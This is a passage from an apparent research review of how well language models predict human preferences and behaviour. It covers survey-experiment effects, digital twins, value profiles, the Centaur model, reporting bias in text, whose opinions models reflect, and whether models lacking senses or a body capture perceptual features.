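Some of the changed sentences look like misprints, and a model might have read "shave" as "shame", even though the instructions warned that odd words were deliberate. That explanation works less well for the prisoners. People disagreed more about the changed versions, but about 190 of them rated each version, so the averages are accurate to within about 0.3 points. The drop is therefore real for these four models, which were small or old by the standards of late 2026. They had learned which descriptions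 usually go with praise or blame, but they often missed a detail that reversed the judgment.

### The effects of experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and compare their average answers. The difference between the averages is called the treatment effect. Predicting it requires knowing how the change in wording will affect people's answers, as well as what they usually say.

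*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, a chat model, on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer each version of an experiment as people of various backgrounds would, then took the difference between the versions' average answers as the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

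Some of the results might have been in GPT-4's training data, but *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which could not have been. The correlations were low for field experiments, which observe people in ordinary life, and for differences in effect between groups such as men and women. The predicted effects were also systematically too large, so the model was again better at predicting the order of effects than their size.

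Other tests of GPT-4 found similarly mixed results. In Lippert, Dreber and colleagues' *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), GPT-4's forecasts for one large study of emotions and gender correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but 47 per cent of the interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, with lower accuracy on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Those experiments had already been published, so some of that accuracy may come from memorisation.

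The best protection against this is to test models on results that were not public when they were trained. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to forecast the results. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a chat model, the test covered 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, after its training data ended. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's outcomes normally vary.

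| Forecast | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 |

Real results also contain chance error, because each study samples a limited number of people. Vivalt could subtract this for 538 of the effects. After the subtraction, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 62 per cent lower than that of always forecasting no effect. The model's ranges were also a fair guide to its uncertainty, since they were wider for the effects that proved harder to predict.

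GPT-6 Astra therefore predicted sizes as well as order without having seen the answers. It may have relied more on reports of similar experiments than on what people wrote about their wants. Those reports are also text, but researchers had to measure people to write them.

### Attitudes and actions

Models are worse at predicting what people do than what they think. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had read either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three small chat models, including GPT-4o-mini, received each person's profile and predicted the person's beliefs, support for climate policies and practical action, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

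The models' predictions for individuals were off by 24 to 26 points on average, nearly as accurate as ordinary regressions fitted to the human data, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Showing the models answers from similar real people made their individual predictions more accurate but usually made their estimates of the effects less accurate.

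Predictions were least accurate for action, with individual errors above 40 points. In the human data, belief and action were only weakly related (*r* = 0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's predictions the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the researchers told the model to reason from a psychological theory that links values to behaviour. Reversing a message's argument generally lowered its predicted effect on attitudes, as it should, but changed its predicted effect on action in no consistent direction. The model seems to have predicted people's actions largely from their beliefs, which would mislead anyone who used it to plan for how people will behave.

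### One person's answers

To predict an individual's answers, researchers give a model information about that person and have it answer as they would. Such a simulation is often called a digital twin. In a 2024 study, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used each interview to build a simulation of that person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that these simulations reproduced people's answers to a long-running social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic facts scored about 70 per cent.

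Toubia (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, introduced a public dataset for building such twins, containing 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report that early twins based on it matched people's answers 88 per cent as well as people matched their own when asked again. They also noted that the survey questions in earlier work were well known and might have been in the models' training data. The interviews that Park and colleagues used were not public, so outsiders could not check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

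Peng and colleagues therefore invited people from the dataset back for 19 studies that included newly written questions. Each person's twin was GPT-4.1, a chat model, given that person's earlier answers. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so on a scale of 1 to 7, guessing 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.83.

| Information about each person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
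|---|---|---|
| None, answering at random without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Most of GPT-4.1's accuracy came from predicting how people in general would answer. Five hundred answers added almost nothing to its accuracy beyond 14 demographic facts, but they did improve the correlation across people, which measures how well the model predicts who will give higher answers than others. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation.

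Noise in people's answers can't explain a figure this low. Even if answers to a question correlate at only 0.5 from one occasion to the next, a perfect model of each person's settled view could reach a correlation of about 0.7, the square root of 0.5. Newer models did not help much. The best version Peng and colleagues tried, in a comparison that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.23.

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes this measure from correlation across people for each question. Suppose everyone strongly approves of holidays and strongly disapproves of burglary, with small personal differences. A twin that gives the average answers will correlate closely with any one person's answers across the two questions, but it cannot predict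 which people approve of holidays more than others.

The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers on 154 of 164 measures. Their averages were about a third of a standard deviation from the human averages, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people. That accuracy is useful for a question that no survey has asked, but a small poll would do better.

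The information that best helps models predict an individual's beliefs depends on the subject. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, used the positions that 5,775 people had taken on a debating website. With no information about the person, nine chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters scored 50.5 on average, where guessing scores about 50. Demographic facts raised the average to 56.0, the person's earlier positions to 56.5, and both together to 57.8. The researchers had removed earlier positions that nearly repeated the one being predicted. Demographic facts were most useful for politics and religion, while earlier positions were more useful for subjects such as sport and cars.

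### Writing a person's values down

If the problem is that models lack information about the person, a short description might supply it. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three steps.

1. A chat model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a brief profile of the values that would explain them.
2. A second model, which starts as the base version of Gemma 2 9B and learns from the ratings of other people, predicts the person's remaining ratings from the profile.
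3. The researchers compare its predictions with those of a copy trained without information about the raters. The improvement measures how much usable information the profile contains.

They did this for political opinions, hate speech, toxic conversation and moral judgments. In all four, the profile kept over 70 per cent of the usable information in the ratings it came from. That does not mean its predictions were 70 per cent accurate, because the ratings themselves leave much uncertain. Demographic facts held less information than profiles, except for political opinions, where party allegiance mattered a lot. For toxicity and political opinions, sorting people into eight shared profiles worked about as well as writing a separate profile for each person.

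A few sentences can hold most of what a model can learn from a person's past ratings, so written language is evidently a good way to record one person's preferences. But most people have never written such a description, and here the model needed the person's ratings to produce it.

### Prices, risks and Centaur

Willingness to pay is a demanding test because knowing that customers prefer a waterproof coat to an ordinary one doesn't tell a shop how much more to charge for it. There is little direct evidence on how well models predict it. Peng and colleagues gave their digital twins each person's answers to 40 questions about prices and 34 about economic preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, but mainly as background for predicting other things. They had to exclude open-ended price estimates from the accuracy score because it requires a scale with a minimum and a maximum.

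Their studies did include some well-known quirks of consumer choice. Shoppers choosing between two products often shift towards one of them when offered a third that is clearly worse than that one, and they often pick the middle option of three. The twins showed neither tendency. They strongly favoured a pre-selected option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one designed to test the same thing. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. A model that imitates human choices only in famous experiments has learned what psychologists wrote about people, which may not help it much with unfamiliar choices.

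The same doubt applies to a test of attitudes to risk, because versions of one of its problems have appeared in textbooks for decades. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o, a chat model, take part in three foreign-policy experiments from 2022. One is the textbook problem, which tests whether people choose a riskier response to an epidemic when it is described in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. For people deciding alone, GPT-4o matched the human result in all three experiments. In simulated groups, the effect went in the right direction in five of six comparisons.

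Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, instead trained a model directly on human choices. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Many of these experiments are simple games, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants whose choices were not in its training data.

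| Model | Average loss per choice | Equivalent probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B without fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to what the person did. The last column converts the loss back into a probability, *e*^(−loss).

Centaur's lead comes from training on human choices, so it is not evidence of what text alone supplies. The gap between Centaur and Llama, about 0.2 bits per choice, is closer to a measure of what Llama had not learned from text or could not use without further training. Llama nearly matched psychological models fitted to human data, but its prompt included everything the participant had done so far in the session. Predicting that someone who has picked the left-hand machine nine times in a row will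 pick it again, for example, requires very little knowledge of people.

Centaur also did well on some experiments unlike its training data, but on the reworded moral scenarios it did no better than Llama, with a correlation of 0.61. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this difficulty for preferences. For example, a model can predict that a shopper will take the middle option without showing whether the shopper wants it or has been misled by the display.

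### How much comes from text alone

Most of these results come from chat models, and training on human feedback may have moved their answers closer to people's or further away. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested were more trusting than the people they represented, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. The researchers could not tell whether these differences came from the training text, human feedback or the instructions that developers add to every conversation. Hewitt, Peng, Vivalt and their colleagues all used commercial models whose base versions are not public, so nobody outside the companies can repeat the tests on versions trained without human feedback.

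The few results for a base model suggest that models don't need feedback to predict the easiest of the four targets. Given some rated examples to show the scale, Llama 3.1 70B separated the 30 good and bad actions as well as the chat models did, and it followed the changes in wording somewhat better. Thirty scenarios are too few to show that chat training makes models worse at this task.

Text alone can therefore teach a model which actions people on average admire or condemn, at least when the actions differ widely and the wording is ordinary. The best chat models of 2026 can also predict the size of many average effects, though we don't know how much of that ability comes from text. Opinions in simulated populations still vary too little. The information useful for predicting an individual's judgments and choices is mostly in what that person has said or done, and even with 500 of a person's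 answers, GPT-4.1 could predict little about how that person differed from everyone else.

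## What writing leaves out, and whose preferences it records

A corpus is a biased sample of what people want. People write about the unusual more than the ordinary, they sometimes write what sounds admirable and then do something else, and some groups write far more than others. A model could predict the corpus perfectly and still inherit all of these distortions.

### Black sheep and plane crashes

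Suppose that 1 per cent of sheep are black. Writers mention the colour of half of the black sheep they write about, but of only 0.5 per cent of the white ones, because readers will assume that a sheep is white. In a set of texts that includes 10,000 sheep, writers would mention the colour of 50 of the 100 black sheep and about 50 of the 9,900 white ones. About half of the colour mentions would be "black", so a reader who relied on them would think black sheep were about fifty times as common as they are.

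In general,

odds in text = odds in the world × (rate of mention for black sheep / rate of mention for white sheep).

Here the odds of black to white among colour mentions are 1/99 × 100, or about 1. Anyone who knew that writers mention black a hundred times as readily as white could divide by 100 to recover the true odds, but the colour mentions alone don't reveal that factor. If half of all sheep were black and writers mentioned both colours equally readily, the proportions in the text would be about the same. A larger corpus would give a more precise estimate of those proportions without showing how many sheep are black.

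Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for this kind of distortion in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". They also compared mentions of crashes with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
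|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Some of the mentions refer to crashes in other years and countries, but that could hardly explain a more than 2,000-fold gap between planes and motorcycles.

People leave out what their readers can take for granted, and they favour what their readers will find interesting. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also mention things they value, even when these are unsurprising. A report of a forest fire will mention the homes destroyed and the people hurt, but probably not the chipmunks. This selection makes text a poor record of how often things happen, but it can make text a better record of what people care about. That record is still unreliable, because people rarely mention some of the things they value most, such as breathing.

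### Preferences that everyone shares

Someone who asks a cleaner to do the kitchen floor doesn't add a request not to flood the house. A model that learned what people want from cleaners only by counting their requests would rank avoiding streaks on the windows above avoiding a flood.

A shared preference usually comes up in writing when something violates it, as in insurance claims, angry reviews and apologetic notes about flooded houses. Gordon and Van Durme also suggest looking for sentences that reveal an expectation in passing. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, "Luckily the water didn't reach the carpet" shows that the writer didn't want a wet carpet, and a model has to learn that preference to predict where "luckily" will appear.

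These sources contain much less about mistakes that people rarely make. A human cleaner wouldn't bleach the family photographs to remove fingerprints, so few people have had reason to complain about it. A machine that took its instructions literally might do this, and it would have to infer that this was wrong from more general preferences, such as the wish to keep photographs.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested language models on 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. The models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but they did so inconsistently, and their performance on these requirements was more likely to get worse when the developer updated the model. Putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance, because the models had trouble following long, complicated instructions.

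### Whether larger models overcome the bias

Early results were discouraging. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared how often things happen to people in a lifetime with the scores that three text-only models gave them. The models captured some facts that people rarely state, but their scores were all further from the true frequencies than simple word counts were. BERT greatly overestimated how often people die, possibly because Wikipedia has many biographies of dead people. Given a prompt about a man turning on a tap, the largest GPT-2 model once generated a continuation in which his blood sprayed everywhere.

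Shwartz and Choi also tried using sentences about thwarted expectations, as Gordon and Van Durme had suggested, to help models choose the likelier outcome of an event. This usually made the models less accurate, because they were largely insensitive to negation. For example, one model rated as plausible a sentence in which a cook had run out of onions, "yet, for some reason", his eyes did not water.

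Colours allow a more exact test of what writing leaves out. "Green banana" is over four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the colours of 521 objects. For objects with one usual colour, the best text-only model they tested predicted that colour 43 per cent of the time, about as often as a method based on simple word counts (44 per cent).

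A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) gave the same test to much larger text-only base models. After seeing five examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM named the usual colour 82 and 81 per cent of the time, while the smallest GPT-3 did so 20 per cent of the time. Without examples, the two large models scored 71 and 53 per cent. Text evidently contained enough information to infer the usual colours, even though the most obvious word counts favoured other colours. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have used longer passages, or learned that a word like "most" signals the typical case. Unstated preferences could be recoverable in the same indirect way.

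More data does not always help, however. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and captions. People rarely write captions that mention what is absent from a picture or how its contents are arranged. In one collection of two billion captioned images, only about 0.1 per cent of captions did either. Larger models and more of the same data brought little or no improvement in recognising absence or arrangement. Adding translated captions from other languages did not solve the problem either, which suggests that speakers of different languages leave out much the same things.

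Asking people worked much better. When Kamath and colleagues told caption writers to mention what was absent, the share of captions that did so rose from 2 to 52 per cent. But the writers added only the kinds of information the instructions requested. If the same is true of preferences, a developer would have to ask about each kind of unstated preference, and so would need to know that it exists.

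### What people write and what they do

People often describe themselves as more generous, healthy or cultured than they are, which psychologists call social desirability bias. In a related bias, which economists call hypothetical bias, people say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real. Carefully designed questions can still predict real choices, according to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), but systematic biases remain. For moral decisions, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that people's answers differ more from their conduct when the scenario gives less context. Much of the moral discussion in a corpus concerns scenarios only a few sentences long.

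Votes may be more candid than answers to a researcher. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, imagine a paid rater who might mark a suggestion to watch *Planet Earth* on a relaxing evening as better than one to watch *Love Island*, while privately preferring the second. The researchers trained a model on Reddit votes instead, and found that communities reward different things, such as length on a history forum and sarcasm on a forum about malicious compliance. However, a vote shows which comment someone liked, not what they watched that evening.

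Models seem to overestimate how closely people's behaviour follows their stated attitudes. Li and Ji found that their chat models tied climate beliefs too closely to climate action, so they tried telling the models that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes do. The models' error in estimating a message's effect on action fell by two points for one message, barely changed for another and rose by eight for a third. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) similarly found that simulated respondents' willingness to share misinformation depended too much on whether they believed it and hardly at all on their personal networks.

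Official records provide a stricter check than people's reports of their own behaviour. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) had the chat model GPT-4o and four open-weight models predict who would get a Covid vaccine in two trials, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Before any further training, the open-weight models' estimates of vaccination rates were wrong by up to 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana.

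The researchers then trained the open-weight models on the records of a fifth of each trial's participants. In Sweden, where the questionnaire covered attitudes to vaccines, the models learned to predict individuals' decisions somewhat better than the average rate did. A simple regression on four of those attitude questions did about as well. People's stated attitudes therefore helped predict their decisions, but the models needed records of real decisions to learn how much weight to give those attitudes. In Ghana, people's decisions depended heavily on which village they lived in, and nothing in their demographic profiles showed which villages had high uptake.

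People who lose interest often stop writing. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chat models took over the customer's part at various points, and another model classified the real and simulated replies. Among customers who never paid, 25.1 per cent of real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones. The simulated customers deliberated instead, for example by asking about the price.

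Chen stresses that the error was larger for non-buyers than for buyers. Even a perfect simulator would show some of this difference, because it would have to continue a half-finished conversation without knowing who later paid. It would make non-buyers too inclined to buy and buyers not inclined enough, whereas the chat models made both groups too inclined to buy, though buyers only slightly. Telling the models that they could be uninterested removed about four-fifths of the average bias towards buying. Chen attributes the bias to training that rewards engaged, helpful replies and contains few examples of people drifting away.

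Habits also leave few traces in text, because people carry them out without describing them. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models an instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a simulated home and asked which of the resident's preferences applied. The table shows how often GPT-5.5, a chat model that also accepts video, named the right preference when it received the scene as text. In one condition, it also received written logs of three earlier episodes from the same resident.

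| Type of preference | With three earlier episodes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Where things go and how to handle them | 92% | 82% |
| The order in which to do tasks | 78% | 19% |

General knowledge was a good guide to where food belongs, but it rarely showed whether a particular person wipes the counter before or after putting the shopping away. The researchers chose the simulated homes' preferences themselves, so the 82 per cent measures agreement with their list and might be lower in real kitchens.

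### Whose answers models give

Opinion surveys include many people who never post online, so researchers can use them to check whose views a model reproduces. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues put questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel to several models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. They measured the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that must move along the answer scale to turn one set of answers into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models trained on human feedback came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off.

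Three other studies made comparisons between countries, mostly with chat models.

- Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions of answers. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.
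- Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, also used the World Values Survey. GPT's answers resembled a country's answers less the further that country was from the United States culturally, with a correlation of −0.70.
- Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on a map of countries' values drawn from the Integrated Values Surveys. All five fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

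Multiple-choice answers are an unreliable basis for such comparisons. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options, and that correcting for this moves the answers towards an even spread. A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided, so a model that answers at random will appear closer to a group that splits 55 to 45 than to one that splits 90 to 10. Chat models also often write a different answer from the one they assign the highest probability.

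### Absence, averaging and chat training

A group's preferences can be missing from a model's answers because the group wrote little of the corpus. Its members may have no internet access, or may mostly use a language with little written material online. Much of what the corpus contains about the group may come from outsiders, and changing the prompt cannot recover preferences that nobody recorded. According to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), some of the 39 models tested on the American Community Survey, a large government survey, were much less accurate for certain racial and income groups.

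A group's preferences can also be lost in an average, even when the group is well represented in the corpus. Suppose that 80 per cent of a town's writers want the shops to open on Sundays and 20 per cent don't. A base model that predicts 80 to 20 for an unknown resident is correct. But most people who write about shops don't mention their age or religion, so the model may give nearly the same prediction for a churchgoer. A user who always takes the model's most likely answer will never see the minority's preference.

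Chat training can narrow the range further. A common method rewards a model for high-scoring replies but applies a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. In the ideal case, this multiplies the base model's odds of giving one reply over another by *e*^(Δ*r*/β), where Δ*r* is the difference between their rewards. If 80 per cent of raters favour Sunday opening, the standard formula for preference labels gives Δ*r* = ln 4. A base model with 4 to 1 odds of supporting Sunday opening would then have odds of 16 to 1 with β = 1, so it would support it 94 per cent of the time, or over 98 per cent with β = 0.5. Raters seldom judge replies about Sunday shopping, and the ones a company hires may not resemble the town, so real training could also push the model in another direction.

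Comparing base and chat versions of a model on the same questions helps to separate these causes. Santurkar and colleagues did this and found that the two versions matched different people's opinions, which suggests that chat training caused the change. The gaps in the base models must have come from the corpus, from averaging or from how the researchers asked the questions.

Models often exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the differences within them. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulated conservatives opposed price regulation more consistently than real ones did, and the simulated people's judgments of fairness varied less than those of the people they copied. When Batistoni and colleagues gave models participants' profiles, three of the four open-weight models applied the same stereotype of vaccinated people in both countries, predicting that vaccination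 would rise steeply with income, education and altruism. The real data showed little sign of this.

### Whether prompting recovers minority views

A corpus also contains memoirs, forum posts, sermons and court testimony from minorities. A group that produced a thousandth of a trillion-word corpus would have contributed a billion words. The group's preferences could be in the model even if the model's default answers don't reflect them. If so, a prompt that names the group might bring them out.

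This works in part. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that Argyle and colleagues found that prompts with demographic details could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. Tao and colleagues told models to answer as a person from a given country, which improved the more recent models' match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries but not for the rest. Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country moved answers towards those of its people but sometimes produced stereotypes, and that translating the questions did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues cite three studies in which models underrepresented social groups even when given a persona.

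One likely reason is that a label such as "a Nigerian woman" appears more often in writing about Nigerian women than in their own. People describing their lives to others like them don't need to name the group they all belong to, so reporting bias hides who wrote some of the most useful testimony. Samples of what a group's members think may therefore be a better prompt than the group's name. Mahbub and colleagues' predictions for Nigeria improved greatly with four true answers, though those answers came from a survey, not the corpus.

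## Tests of what is lost without senses or a body

People rarely describe how a ripe peach feels in the hand, because most of their readers have held one. A model trained only on text cannot touch a peach and has few descriptions to learn from instead. To find out how much this matters, researchers have asked models and people the same questions about words, colours, sounds and flavours. Most of these questions are about perception rather than preference, but many preferences are about how things taste, feel, sound or look.

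### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings from two large surveys. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on seven features that don't refer to a particular sense, such as how exciting a word is, how easy it is to imagine, and its valence (pleasantness). In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body.

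The models got almost the same instructions as the people. They kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. None of the four was a base model, and GPT-3.5 was trained with feedback from people who had senses.

The table shows how closely the two OpenAI models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings. The last three rows come from an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

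| Feature | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Excitement | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Feeling of control | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Valence bears most directly on preference, and the text-only GPT-3.5 did almost as well on it as GPT-4. Correlations with human ratings were 0.78 for PaLM, also text-only, and 0.87 for Gemini. Against a second set of human ratings, GPT-3.5 scored 0.83 but PaLM only 0.44, so not every text-only model predicts valence reliably. Plisiecki's word vectors, trained only on web text, had reached 0.73, so a fairly high score does not require human feedback.

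Xu and colleagues also counted how often a model agreed with individual raters at least about as well as the raters agreed with one another. This happened in 16 of 28 comparisons for the Glasgow features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. All six cases for the senses and actions came from GPT-4. On valence, all four models agreed with individual raters better than two raters usually agreed with each other, but that may only mean that the models' ratings were close to the human average.

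A third comparison used several features together to measure which words each rater or model treated as similar. The OpenAI models' agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow features, but 0.21 lower for actions. The Google models' agreement was 0.23 lower for the senses and 0.22 lower for actions. Neither company's models clearly showed a steady decline from non-sensory features to senses to actions on this measure, although that decline is a fair summary of the study as a whole.

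The researchers offer two explanations for the weak results on actions, but the ratings can't distinguish between them. People may write less about their movements than about what they see and hear, or understanding movement may depend more on having a body.

### Whether pictures explain the difference

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features people associate with sight. The strength of this association accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between features. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26 per cent. Xu and colleagues think learning from images probably helped, but acknowledge that the companies published too little about the models to isolate its effect. GPT-4 may also have been larger, with better text to learn from and better training afterwards.

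Two of their own results suggest that these other differences matter. First, GPT-4 matched individuals' taste ratings about as well as other people did, while GPT-3.5 fell far short, even though people's taste ratings are almost unrelated to their sight ratings (a correlation of 0.01). Second, DeepSeek-V3, a text-only chat model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Model size alone also seems to help. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that larger models' ratings of sensory words were closer to people's, though every model's ratings still differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from one another's.

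A better test compares models that differ mainly in whether they learned from images, and gives both only text. The results conflict. In *Grounded Concreteness* (2026), Llama models trained on images matched human ratings of word concreteness more closely than their text-only counterparts did, and their advantage in answering questions was largest for questions about concrete things. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found the opposite with two pairs of Qwen3 models. When the models rated nouns on 14 kinds of experience, the text-only versions' ratings correlated with people's at 0.70 and 0.51, and the image-trained versions' at 0.52 and 0.46.

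*A failure of Imagination* (October 2026) reports that when the input is text, models trained on images usually represent visual structure no better than their text-only counterparts. As a remedy, it tests training a model to predict, from a written description, the internal activations that the matching picture would have produced. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about knowledge of categories, such as which things are animals. According to *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026), some comparisons with brain activity favour models trained on images and others favour text-only ones.

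The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is therefore a poor estimate of what sight adds, because much of it may come from other differences between the two models. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

### What comes to mind unprompted

A rating question specifies which feature to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues avoided giving this cue by asking 21 chat models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. The researchers used another language model to sort the answers into categories and checked that sorting by hand gave nearly the same results.

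| Source of the answers | Feelings and other internal states | Associations with other words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers then checked whether the models' responses mentioned feelings, senses or other people for the same nouns as people's responses did. The best model's correlation was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. People responded to German nouns and the models to English translations, which may have lowered the models' scores a little. But a second experiment with different words and categories gave nearly the same result, 0.37 compared with 0.92. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

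When the same models rated nouns directly for qualities like emotion, morality and taste, the best reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tests, the models averaged 78 per cent of the highest possible correlation when rating and 32 per cent when listing. Much of the information is evidently in the models, but their lists don't reflect it as people's lists do.

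This could affect advice. Someone who asks an assistant to compare two care homes might get a list of fees, staffing levels and bus routes, with no mention of how it feels to give up one's own home, even though the assistant might rate that loss as very painful if asked. Telling models to draw on their own memories lowered GPT-5.4's correlation from 0.30 to 0.24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.26 to 0.16.

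Chat training may be partly responsible. Given the same prompt, the text-only base version of Qwen3 8B correlated with people at 0.45, compared with 0.36 for the chat version. It also mentioned internal states more often, in 22.5 per cent of answers compared with 17.6 per cent. The base version needed three worked examples to do the task, and Chlapanis and colleagues showed that the choice of examples can shift its answers by several percentage points. The base version gave even more word associations than the chat version.

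Fiction is another test because writers can usually choose how much to say about smells, textures and aches. In *The Zero Body Problem*, Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) compared stories that people and 19 chat models wrote in response to the same 1,000 prompts from a Reddit forum. They scored each story by looking up its words in the Lancaster Norms and a list of concreteness ratings, giving rarer words more weight.

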